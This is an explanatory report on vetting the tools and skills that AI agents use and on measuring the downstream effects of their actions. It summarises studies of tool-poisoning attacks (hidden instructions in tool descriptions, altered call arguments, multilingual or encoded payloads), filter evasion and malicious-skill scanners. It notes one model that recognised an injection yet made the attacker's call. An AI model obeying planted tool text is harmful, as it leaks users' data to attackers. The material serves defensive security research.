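# Checking the tools AI agents use and measuring the downstream effects of their actions

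## How agents use tools, and what there is to check and measure

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions as well as answer questions. The agent acts through tools, which are functions or outside services that read sources such as databases and web pages, or change things such as files and customer records. Outsiders write many of these tools, and the organisation that runs the agent may know little about them. It needs to find out whether a tool is fit for its agent to use and how the agent's actions affect other systems.

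The software that runs an agent gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes either an answer or a request to use one of the tools. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the model gives an answer or the software reaches some limit. Because the model only produces text, which ordinary software turns into an action, a program or a person can block or record the action before the software carries it out.

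### One tool call, step by step

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in November 2024. Before that, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of software (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Any application that follows MCP can use any program that offers tools through it. Such a program is called an MCP server, whether it runs on a remote computer or on the user's own laptop.

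The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the sequence of steps in a tool call. The weather tool below comes from the standard's *Tools* page (2026), which defines the messages.

1. The agent's software asks the server for its tools. The server returns a name, a description in plain language and a schema (a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts) for each one. Here the name is `get_weather`, the description is a single sentence, and the schema demands one piece of text, the location.
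2. The software merges the lists from all connected servers and puts them in front of the model.
3. The model reads the names and descriptions, picks a tool and fills in its arguments: `get_weather`, with "New York" as the location.
4. The software intercepts this request and sends it to the right server. Under the Model Context Protocol specification a person should be able to refuse the call at this point, though the wording is a recommendation and not a requirement.
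5. The server executes the call and returns a result, in this case the temperature and the state of the sky, or else an error message.
6. The software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. If the server rejected a travel date because it lay in the past, the model can correct the date and retry.

The version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released on 28 July 2026 removed the session and the opening handshake described in older accounts, and every request now carries all the information the server needs to process it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Two consequences matter for monitoring agents. For remote servers, the name of the tool is now in the message header, so a gateway (a program between agent and tools that allows, blocks and records calls) can act on it without opening the body. And a server that has to keep information between calls, such as the contents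 of a shopping basket, can return an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument, so a record of the arguments shows which calls belong together.

Text written by outsiders reaches the model twice in this sequence, as the tool's description before the call and as the tool's result after it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several kinds of weakness to the model treating both descriptions and retrieved content as trusted context when it writes the arguments for its next call.

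A server may also add, remove or alter tools at any time, and it may offer different tools to callers with different credentials. The agent's software can subscribe to notices of these changes, but delivery is not guaranteed, and in the weather example the software may keep using a stored copy of the tool list for five minutes. A reviewer who inspects the list therefore sees only what one account received at one moment.

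### Local servers, remote servers and skills

A local server is a package installed on the machine where the agent runs. It runs under the user's identity and, as Padilla describes, inherits access to the user's files and environment, which often contain passwords and access keys. A remote server runs on its operator's computers and usually serves many users at once. It cannot open files on the user's machine by itself, but it gets whatever the model puts into the arguments and whatever the user's access token (a digital key that a service issues) unlocks in other services.

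A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for handling PDF files. At the start, the model sees only the skill's name and description. If the task requires the skill, the agent loads the main instruction file and may then load a second file on filling in forms. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts form fields. The agent can run this script without loading its code into the model's context, so an agent may execute code that the model has never read.

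What a skill can access depends on where it runs. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, says in its list of skill risks that skills run with the full permissions of the agent that hosts them. According to Li and colleagues, however, the same skill file runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's programming interface but with full local privileges under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since gained its own isolation modes. OWASP's statement is best treated as the default assumption until someone has checked the particular installation. Li and colleagues add that approving a skill once, at installation, gives it lasting authority, whereas an agent's software may request approval again before each MCP call.

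The three also differ in who can change them after a review. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool's description at any time, without the user doing anything. A local server changes when the user installs an update, which gives a chance to inspect it, though Schneider thinks few people look at what changed. A skill's folder stays the same until someone edits or replaces it, but a bundled script can download and run other code, so the skill's behaviour can change even when its files don't. A local server that fetches code or data as it runs can also change its behaviour this way.

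### Five questions about a tool

"Appropriate" covers several separate matters, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others:

1. Who supplies the tool?
2. What does its code do?
3. What does its text tell the model?
4. What authority does it receive?
5. Does it suit this task and this data?

Whoever installs a tool now has to identify its supplier, a job that store reviews used to do in part. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI required every ChatGPT plugin, the forerunner of these tools, to be reviewed before it entered the store. MCP has no such requirement, and according to Li and colleagues, neither do the major skill marketplaces. Names are little help in identifying the supplier, because the MCP specification doesn't require server names to be unique, and two unrelated servers may each offer a tool called `search`.

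Reviewers can read the code of most skills and many local servers. Anthropic advises users to check every file in a skill from a less trusted source, especially code dependencies and anything that connects to outside networks. For a remote server, the reviewer may have no code to read, and even published code is weak evidence about the running service. Padilla notes that a live server can differ from its entry in a registry (a catalogue of servers or skills) because of version differences, added software layers or the operator's settings. Testing the live server from outside avoids this problem, but it only samples the server's behaviour. The results can also go out of date, because MCP requires neither signatures nor pinning (fixing a tool to one reviewed version). Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *MCPThreatHive* that a server may therefore behave differently after an audit than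 during it.

A tool's text needs its own review because it can steer the model even when the code is harmless. Shen and colleagues point out that anyone who can write to a field the model reads can influence the model's choices without changing any program logic. Tool poisoning does this deliberately by hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Annotations in a tool definition can also mislead. For example, `readOnlyHint` marks a tool as one that changes nothing, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers warn in their post on annotations that a server can attach this label to a tool that deletes files, and nothing in the protocol will prevent it. Under the standard, agent software should distrust annotations from untrusted servers and treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. The maintainers concede that agent software varies in how strictly it follows these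 defaults.

Software outside the model can enforce limits on a tool's authority. An access token may grant access to every file and administrative function, or only to a few read operations. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a narrow token and adding rights when a particular operation needs them. For local servers, the equivalent is a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. Skills are harder to restrict because their format has no binding declaration of what a skill needs. Li and colleagues argue that without one, neither a user nor an auditing program can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough.

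The fifth question is separate because an honest, well-built tool with modest permissions can still be wrong for the job. The maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, which may or may not be dangerous depending on what other tools the agent has. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers demonstrated it with a calendar server, a tool for running code and a calendar event whose description contained an attacker's instructions. A reviewer could reasonably approve the calendar server and the code tool one at a time, because the danger comes from combining them. The fifth question therefore needs a new answer whenever someone connects another tool to the agent.

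### Ways of classifying tools

A reviewer needs categories to sort tools before examining them one by one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held a workshop on such categories with about 140 experts in January 2025. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, lists seven ways to categorize tools that participants raised: function, access, risk, reliability, modality (such as plain text or robot commands), monitoring and autonomy. NIST developed two of them into tables.

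The table sorts tools by function into three groups. Perception tools take in information, from an internal database or a web search. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, planners and memory, help the model work with the information it has. Action tools affect the environment directly by logging in to accounts, running code, operating a computer, phoning people or calling other agents.

The table by access classifies tools by what they may do and where they operate. Read-only access includes looking up internal documents in a trusted environment and researching on the open web in an untrusted one. Constrained writing includes using a single application's interface in a trusted environment and operating a browser in an untrusted one. Free writing access includes coding in a trusted repository and, in an untrusted environment, operating a whole computer.

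To assess risk, the participants asked how severe the possible harm is, whether the action's effects last and compound, and whether anyone can reverse it. A tool's documentation often shows what it does, and its settings show what it can access, but its risk depends on where the organisation deploys it, as NIST acknowledges. Two companies can therefore correctly give the same tool different ratings. The exercise gathered expert opinion, and NIST offers the categories as a shared vocabulary. It reports no test of whether tools in the riskier categories do more damage.

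### Direct and downstream effects

The workshop's monitoring category is relevant to the second task, measurement. Some tools leave logs or transcripts that an investigator can use, while others require new methods to observe the effects of their actions. A hypothetical case illustrates the limits of using a log.

A furniture supplier has an agent that answers customer email and can call a tool named `update_customer`. One customer writes that its delivery address is out of date. The agent updates the record but enters the wrong street number. The supplier's billing program issues a new invoice for open orders whenever an address changes, and the mail system sends it automatically. Overnight, the delivery partner's system copies the supplier's customer records, including the error.

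The change to the record is the direct effect, meaning the change that the tool call makes in the system it addresses. The rest are downstream effects, which are later changes that the direct effect causes in other systems or for other parties.

| Step | Effect | In the agent's own log? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes the customer record | Direct | Yes: the call, its arguments and the server's reply | Change history of the customer database |
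| Billing program issues an invoice | Downstream | No | Billing records |
| Mail system sends the invoice | Downstream | No | Mail server's log, customer's inbox |
| Partner's system copies the wrong address | Downstream | No | Partner's records, which the supplier may have no right to see |

The log contains the server's reply that the update succeeded, but someone has to read the record again to learn what the database now holds. In this case, the log entry would make it look as if the task had been done correctly. The tool's author could have the reply include the new invoice number, and the agent might come across the invoice in a later task, but MCP doesn't ensure either. The specification recommends logging but doesn't require it.

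Tracing the partner's copy back to its source is even harder. Schneider notes that MCP does not inherently pass on which user made a request, so the database's history may show only a shared service account. Some servers also forward a user's access token to another service unchanged. The standard forbids this, partly because the other service's log may then attribute the request to the wrong source.

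Measuring an agent's effects also requires a baseline for comparison. If the billing program would have sent an invoice that day anyway, the agent caused only the wrong address on it. Undoing the direct effect does not undo the effects that followed from it. When an employee corrects the street number, the first invoice stays in the customer's inbox, and the correction triggers a second one.

The supplier's agent had no email tool and no access to billing or to the partner. Those systems acted with their own permissions once the record changed. The agent's permissions limited what it could change directly, but the connections behind the customer record determined how far a mistake could spread, which security engineers call the blast radius. If `update_customer` had queued address changes for an employee to approve, the employee could have caught the wrong number before it reached other systems.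 A reviewer deciding whether the tool should be able to change addresses at all would have needed a list of the systems that react to that field, and an investigator measuring the damage afterwards would have to start from the same list.

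## Experiments with poisoned tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is the planting of hidden instructions in a tool's description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) traces it to April 2025, when the security company Invariant Labs used it to extract data through Claude Desktop and the programming editor Cursor. Researchers have since measured success rates for single models ranging from under 1% to over 70%, partly because they counted different things as success.

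### Why a tool's text can steer a model

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and an instruction inside a tool's description can have the same form as one from the user. MCP carries no metadata that would let the model tell the two apart.

The model reads the supplier's text in the tool's description, the descriptions of its inputs, and the result it returns. When the model calls `get_weather`, for example, it reads the description of the location field while filling in the arguments. An instruction in any of these three places can affect what the model does next.

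A poisoned description can affect the model's behavior even if the model never uses that tool. The model receives the descriptions from all connected servers together, so an attacker can put a rule about sending email in the description of a weather tool. The model may then apply that rule when it calls the user's own email tool, which already has the permissions the attacker needs. Someone reading the log would find only a call to a trusted tool.

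Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *MCPTox* that an attack text has to be worded for the place where it appears. They took attack texts that an older test suite, InjecAgent, had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. On one small Qwen model, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, against 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. They hypothesize that a tool result carries weight because it is the newest text the model has, whereas a description is one standing entry among many, so an instruction there needs a condition that says when to act. The descriptions they wrote also named the harmful action and gave a plausible reason for it.

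### Kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues tested three designs for poisoned tools. In the first, the tool imitates a common function, such as telling the time, and diverts the model to a more powerful tool when the user asks for that function. In the second, it poses as a background check that must run before certain actions, such as any work with files. The third keeps the action the user chose but changes one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Changing an argument succeeded most often, in 46.7% of valid tests on average, compared with 36.7% for the imitated function and 26.7% for the fake background check. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to detect because the call is otherwise the one the user wanted.

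Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace compiled a longer list of 25 classes and wrote 45 scenarios that cover 23 of them. Twenty-six scenarios put the instruction in a tool's description. Others put it in parameter descriptions, tool results or annotations. Some scenarios split the instruction into pieces, encode it or write it in another language. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance duty succeeded in 66.0% of runs. Instructions hidden by Unicode encoding succeeded in none of 209 valid runs.

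The rates for single classes are weak evidence because most of them rest on one scenario. Each scenario could run in at most 216 combinations of model and agent software, and ten of the 14 classes in the results have only slightly fewer valid runs than that. The highest rate was 51.9% over 208 runs, for "parameter binding" (roughly, control over the values in a call). Another wording of the same idea might have produced a quite different rate. Four scenarios mention a mechanism, such as streaming or a notice that the tool list has changed, without using it, so their results show whether a model accepts a claim about the mechanism, not whether the mechanism is safe.

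### From intended calls to calls that ran

The 2025 benchmark measured the tool calls that models wrote, without executing them. Wang and colleagues took 353 tools from 45 real servers, added one poisoned tool at a time to the list in the model's instructions, and gave the model an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would have done the intended harm. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of tests.

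A written call is some way short of a theft. The file may not exist, the tool may reject the arguments, or the agent may read a password and never send it anywhere. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore built a test in which the tools ran. It had four parts, all on one computer:

- a folder of files containing a planted secret
- a legitimate server with five working tools, three for files and two for web requests
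- a malicious server that supplied the poisoned text for each scenario
- a monitored web server that stood in for the attacker's machine and logged every request it received

The researchers gave each agent a harmless task and recorded every tool call. They repeated the test in 12 frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents, to see whether the frameworks gave any protection. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included for comparison. With 18 models and 45 scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations. The researchers skipped 268 and another 237 ended in errors, which left 9,215 valid runs.

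A program judged each run in two ways. It searched the calls that the framework had sent out for the monitored server's address, the secret or a read of the planted file, and it checked the monitored server's log for a request during the run. Either finding counted as a successful attack. By this rule 2,113 runs succeeded, or 22.9%. The successes fall into three tiers of evidence:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all valid runs |
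|---|---|---|---|
| The framework sent out a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The monitored server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The monitored server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Verified theft of the secret thus occurred in 255 of 9,215 valid runs, about 2.8%. This is far below the headline figure, but it is a lower bound, as the first row of the table shows. In 1,067 of those 1,371 runs, the model called a tool on the malicious server itself. That tool was a stub that recorded the call and returned a canned reply without sending anything on. A real attacker running the server would have received whatever the model had put into the arguments. Shaikh and Montaruli identify these calls by the address they contained and don't report how many also contained the secret, so the number that would have been thefts is unknown.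 In another 290 runs the model read the planted file, which involves no network traffic, and in the last 14 it used a tool that the scenario had prohibited.

The 72.8% from 2025 can't be compared directly with any of these numbers. It is the result for the most vulnerable model, and the corresponding maximum in the 2026 study is 49.7%. The two studies also define a successful attack differently. Wang and colleagues counted calls that never ran as successes, which raises their figure. But they counted calls to the poisoned tool itself as failures because they were not stealthy, which lowers it. Such calls made up 18.9% of their failures. In the 2026 study, calls to the attacker's own tools are the largest group of successes.

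A smaller experiment in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) suggests that completed harm can be much more common than 2.8%. Tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of 860 runs. Hao and Tan counted a success only when protected data reached a destination the attacker controlled or a powerful action ran with values the attacker had chosen, and the recorded messages linked that outcome to the attacker's input. They ignored the agent's own account of what it had done, because agents can omit or misdescribe the tools they used. The result is probably close to 22.9% by coincidence, since they tested only four older OpenAI models in three invented workflows (email, documents and cryptocurrency).

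### Differences between models

The choice of model made by far the largest difference in the Dynatrace experiment. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 465 valid runs with Claude Fable 5 (0.4%) and in 245 of 493 with Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%). The success rate was below 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, and near 44% for each of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

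Newer data don't support a general rule that more capable models are easier to poison. Earlier results had suggested that they are, because they follow instructions better. Wang and colleagues saw this in the Qwen3 family, where turning on the smallest version's reasoning mode raised its attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. In the newer data, Anthropic's latest models (Claude Haiku 4.5 at 12.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 14.5%) did far better than its previous generation, while Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is the effort each provider puts into safety training, though they couldn't measure it.

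In the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 valid runs, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those runs it described the text as a prompt injection (an instruction planted in material the model reads) and then made the attacker's call anyway. A warning in an agent's output therefore doesn't prove that the agent resisted the attack.

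Claude Fable 5 scored low, but part of its protection came from the provider's content filter, which blocked a number of requests before the model produced any output. The study excludes these requests as errors. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but that would be unfair because nothing is stolen when a request is blocked.

DeepSeek-R1's score is harder to interpret. It was 3.6% here, but Wang and colleagues measured 70.9% for a model of the same name. The model version, attack texts and definition of success may all have differed. DeepSeek-R1 may also have looked resistant because it seldom managed to use its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not check whether each combination of model and framework could complete the same task without poisoning, so it is unknown whether this happened.

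The scenarios derive from published techniques, so a model may also have scored well because its training data contained similar attacks. The scores can go out of date, because eight of the 18 model names used have no dated version and may now refer to different models than they did during the tests, which ran from 22 to 24 July 2026. Two complete runs gave overall rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other and the same verdict in 93.5% of combinations, so the results are a reliable record of the models that providers were serving then.

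### What frameworks and finished applications contribute

None of the 12 configurations inspects tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found where each library passes the server's text to the model unchanged. Averaged across models, nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, a spread that chance could easily produce. For a single model, the rate typically varied by about 10 percentage points across those nine, and for Llama 4 Maverick by 36.5. Changing the framework can therefore change the rate substantially for one model without making agents safer in general.

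Two frameworks scored lower, both by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 runs ended before the model received anything and counted as failed attacks. Without those runs the rate would be 123 of 492, or 25.0%, in the middle of the main group. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a different name.

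AG2's rate was 4.6%, and none of its runs sent a request to the monitored server. Its models still wrote the harmful calls, but the part of AG2 that executes calls rarely completed the outgoing ones. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for security because of this result, since connecting the tools differently would let the calls through. Smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. Its models act by writing program code, and they receive the tool descriptions as comments on Python objects. The researchers believe that safety training on ordinary tool lists carries over poorly to this format.

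The way the researchers connected the servers weakens the comparison. When two tools had the same name, five frameworks would have failed or dropped one of them, so for these frameworks the researchers used their own code to merge the tool lists and keep the malicious version. This favoured the attacker in 14 of the 45 scenarios, where a default installation might not have kept the malicious tool.

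People often use agents through finished applications, which add approval windows and warnings to the model and the library. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four poisoned tools on seven such applications in November 2025. They rated 16 of the 28 combinations safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Cursor was unsafe in all four tests. Five applications did not check tool descriptions, and the other two did some checking.

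Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but they can't establish this from their data because the applications ran on different models. Cursor used several models with its default settings, Gemini CLI used a Google model, and Langflow used an older Claude model. Several of the safe ratings were given because the model refused, and two because a text terminal can't show a disguised link. In the test of running a remote script, Cursor and the programming assistant Cline failed when explicitly told to run it, so this test didn't show whether they would obey a hidden instruction. The observations about approval windows are more useful. Claude Desktop shows the user every argument before a call, but a long one runs off the side of the window, and stolen text can be in the part that users don't scroll to. The researchers add that people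 who see many such windows get into the habit of approving them.

### Filtering the descriptions

A framework could scan descriptions when it registers a tool. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote such a filter, which checks for encoded text, lengths over 500 characters, and phrases typical of instructions to a model. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. It also flagged nine (7.2%) of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

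Every detection came from the check for instruction phrases. The check for encoded text caught nothing because it searched for two common encodings (Base64 and hexadecimal), and the scenarios used a simple letter substitution. Some of the 25 scenarios that got through delivered the instruction outside the description, for instance in a tool's result, and the filter checks only descriptions. Others phrased it as a policy, wrote it in another language or hid it in invisible characters.

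Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool for a good reason, such as recommending a newer version. Harmless text can also resemble an attack when it warns against one. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, uses search patterns with exceptions so that they don't flag a description that tells the model not to treat some text as an instruction.

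Such error rates weigh heavily if poisoned tools are rare. Suppose that a company scans 1,000 tools, ten of them poisoned, and that the filter performs as it did in the test. It would flag four or five of the poisoned tools along with about 71 harmless ones. A reviewer could read 75 short descriptions in an afternoon, so the filter might still be worth having, but the company would have missed more than half of the attacks. (Programs that scan skills face a similar trade-off with longer texts and code.)

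A real attacker could also adapt, but the 45 scenarios in these experiments were fixed. Wang and colleagues note the same limit in their own work. Someone who can run the filter can rewrite a poisoned description until it passes, possibly without weakening it much. When Wang and colleagues added the blatant commands that a filter looks for, the success rate rose by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MCP-ITP, a program that generates poisoned descriptions automatically, which reached a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection. That figure counts calls that models wrote, as in the 2025 benchmark. Nobody has yet tested adaptive attacks while also checking what left the machine.

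### Five reports to vendors, five rejections

Before publication, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations. All five came back rejected, for reasons that point in different directions.

LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the tested libraries, received two reports. One said that its library passes on server text unchecked. LangChain replied that the library is meant to pass the information along exactly as the server gives it and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The other report concerned a function that skips checking a call's arguments against the tool's schema, and LangChain replied that this was intended. The developers of the official MCP software kit received a report about servers that change a tool after the user has approved it. They replied that the agent's software should protect against this by reviewing tool calls.

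Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, which is a separate project from the AG2 library used in the experiment. It reasoned that an attacker would already have to control the server and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Haystack's developer, deepset, likewise expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service.

The argument about trusted servers is strongest for local ones. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, a malicious local server can run any code simply because the user has started it. In the Dynatrace experiment, the malicious server ran on the same computer as the planted secret, so a real one could have opened the file without using a model, unless something had restricted its access. The operator of a remote server may be able to reach the user's files only through the text sent to the model.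 The same text can be sent over a remote connection, although the experiment did not test one.

The specification doesn't share the assumption of trust. Its rule is to distrust any description of a tool's behaviour, including annotations, that comes from an untrusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that every layer relies on another to do the checking, and that the only remaining defence is the models' own resistance, which no provider guarantees. People still disagree about who should do the checking. The only change to come from the five reports was deepset's promise to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

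## Tests of the scanners that vet skills

Several companies and research groups offer scanners that do part of this checking for skills. A scanner examines a skill's folder before anyone installs the skill and returns a verdict or a list of alerts. Two figures describe its performance: recall, the share of malicious skills it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags. Judging a scanner requires both figures. In one of the tests below, a tool flagged every malicious skill in the collection but also flagged all 4,000 harmless ones.

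### Three kinds of scanner

The oldest method is pattern matching, which compares a skill's files with a list of suspicious features. A static scanner reads the text and code without running them and looks for features such as an exposed password or a command that downloads and executes a program. VirusTotal, a Google service, sends files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against reputation lists. Neither tool can judge whether an action suits the skill's purpose. For example, downloading a program makes sense for a skill that deploys software but probably not for one that proofreads letters.

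A scanner can instead give the skill's text to a language model and ask whether the skill is malicious. The model reads the instructions and scripts together, so it can compare the actions they call for with the skill's stated purpose. Its answer is still a prediction based on text, and it can't cover code that the skill downloads later.

The third method is to have an agent use the skill in a sandbox while monitoring software records the programs that start, the files that change and the network connections it attempts. This gives evidence of behaviour only for that run. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, point out that some skills act only with particular inputs, credentials or outside services, so a run without suspicious events doesn't prove a skill is harmless.

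### A benchmark of malicious skills

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public marketplaces, took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and generated the other 3,214 because the skills they found in circulation covered only a few kinds of attack.

To generate a skill, the researchers had a language model with its refusals disabled add a known attack to a copy of an ordinary skill. The model also listed the evidence the attack should leave, such as a connection to a certain domain. A real coding agent then used the skill in a monitored sandbox. The researchers kept the skill if the listed evidence appeared in the records, or if a second language model reported at least 70% confidence that the behaviour had occurred. This left 3,214 of 3,757 candidates.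 Two researchers checked a random 300 of them by hand and agreed with every label. They also read each of the 703 skills from the marketplaces.

The labels are better supported for attacks in code than for attacks in written instructions. Code leaves traces of files, processes and connections, but an instruction may change only what the agent writes. For attacks in instructions, the procedure also accepted a skill when the agent recognised the injected instruction and refused it. In those cases, the label shows that the text contains an attack, which is enough to test a scanner, but it doesn't show that the attack works.

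Guo and colleagues used the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent, as their harmless skills. They treated them as harmless because they were popular and had passed the marketplace's own screening.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Patterns and language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with language model | Patterns and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
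| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Patterns | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| Cisco, patterns only | Patterns | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk | Patterns | 28.7% | 82 |
| Sentry, patterns only | Patterns | 28.7% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines and reputation | 21.6% | 4 |

The four configurations not shown had recall between 8.7% and 44.6%. Most pattern scanners missed more than half of the malicious skills, while the three best configurations that used a language model caught most of them but also flagged between 15% and 37% of the harmless ones. Guo and colleagues attribute both the misses and the false alarms to the fact that legitimate and malicious skills alike install helper programs, run commands and ask for access keys. Whether such a step is an attack depends on whether the skill's stated task requires it.

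Most scanners had more trouble catching attacks written as instructions than attacks written in code. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and Cisco's pattern rules fell from 46.9% to 18.7%. Sentry's full mode still found 97.6% of the attacks in instructions, so the detailed results don't support the paper's summary, which describes the strongest detector as collapsing on such attacks.

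Adding more tools didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues also tested scanners for ordinary software packages and filters for prompt injection. Some flagged nearly everything, and others missed over 80% of the malicious skills. When the researchers required a strong skill scanner and one tool of each kind to agree, the false-positive rate fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the share of malicious skills caught also fell, to about 36%.

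### Why skills from the wild change the ranking

VirusTotal's recall was 21.6% on the whole benchmark but 87.9% on just the 703 skills from the marketplaces. Snyk's recall was also higher on the marketplace skills (77.2%, compared with 28.7% on the whole benchmark), while AI-Infra-Guard's was lower (74.0%, compared with 86.6%).

VirusTotal's overall detection rate on the 703 wild skills almost entirely reflects how well it detects one kind of attack. Of these skills, 609 deliver malware, usually by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Antivirus engines are built to recognise malware and links to it, and VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of the 609. It flagged only three of the 18 skills that steal data, three of the 33 that steal credentials and one of the 15 that seek higher privileges.

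The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills. Guo and colleagues found many of the skills by starting from security companies' public reports. Antivirus companies may have used the same reports to update their engines to recognise those skills, in which case the 87.9% would overstate how well VirusTotal detects a new campaign in its first days.

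The two rankings differ less at the top than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call them almost opposite. Cisco's scanner with a language model found 98.2% of the wild skills, and the results by type of attack imply that Sentry's full mode found at least 92%. VirusTotal moved from ninth of 12 to third or lower.

Neither set of skills gives a scanner's "true" recall. The wild set reflects a few campaigns that had already been discovered, and the generated set covers 108 combinations of attack in roughly equal numbers, a mix that real attackers are unlikely to match. An organisation worried mainly about known malware can give more weight to the result from the wild set. That result provides almost no evidence of how well a scanner detects instructions that redirect an agent, because only 12 of the 703 wild skills attacked the agent's goals, identity or rules.

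### How rarely scanners agree

Scanners seldom flag the same skills, which suggests that they aren't all detecting the same thing with some noise. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh: three whose results the marketplace displays, one from Cisco, and the researchers' own judge based on GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, or 31%. Of these, 6,032 had an alert from a single scanner, and only 33 had alerts from all five.

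The share of skills flagged also depended on where they came from. Across scanners, it ranged from 3.8% to 27.3% on Skills.sh and from 16.7% to 41.9% on ClawHub. No one had established which skills were malicious, so these figures can't show which scanner was right. But the wide ranges show that a headline figure such as "40% of skills are malicious" may depend mostly on the scanner used.

Holzbauer and colleagues then asked whether the rest of a project could explain an alert. Many skills sit in a GitHub repository with other code and documentation, which most scanners ignore. For 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and the researchers' own judge had flagged as serious, they gave a language model extracts from the surrounding repository, at a cost of about one US cent or less per case. After this step only 15 cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

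That result supports the view that most alerts are false, but it doesn't measure how many. The model's input included at most 200 lines of documentation and three code files. A skill's author often wrote the repository too, so the context isn't independent evidence. Two people checked a random sample of 20 repositories and judged all 18 that were still online harmless. With a sample that small, the true share of malicious ones could still be around 15%. The researchers also had to leave out ClawHub, where Guo and colleagues found their wild samples, because its skills have no linked repository.

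*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of overlap in 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The researchers, who work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, compared VirusTotal, a set of static rules and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky authority in a skill's instructions. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. Agreement between any two scanners was only slightly better than chance.

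The scanners disagree partly because they assess different things. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, but its alerts describe what a skill could affect and don't mean that the author did anything wrong. For instance, SkillSpector gave its maximum score of 100 to a skill that copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. The registry's final review rated the same skill clean because its behavior is openly disclosed, and both results can be right.

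That final review classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. These counts aren't a fair measure of the scanners' recall, because the reviewer is a language model, mostly GPT-5.5, that receives the scanners' results before it decides. Koc and colleagues say that humans did not check the verdicts, and they published the data to study disagreement between scanners, not to count malicious skills.

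### What a sandbox run adds

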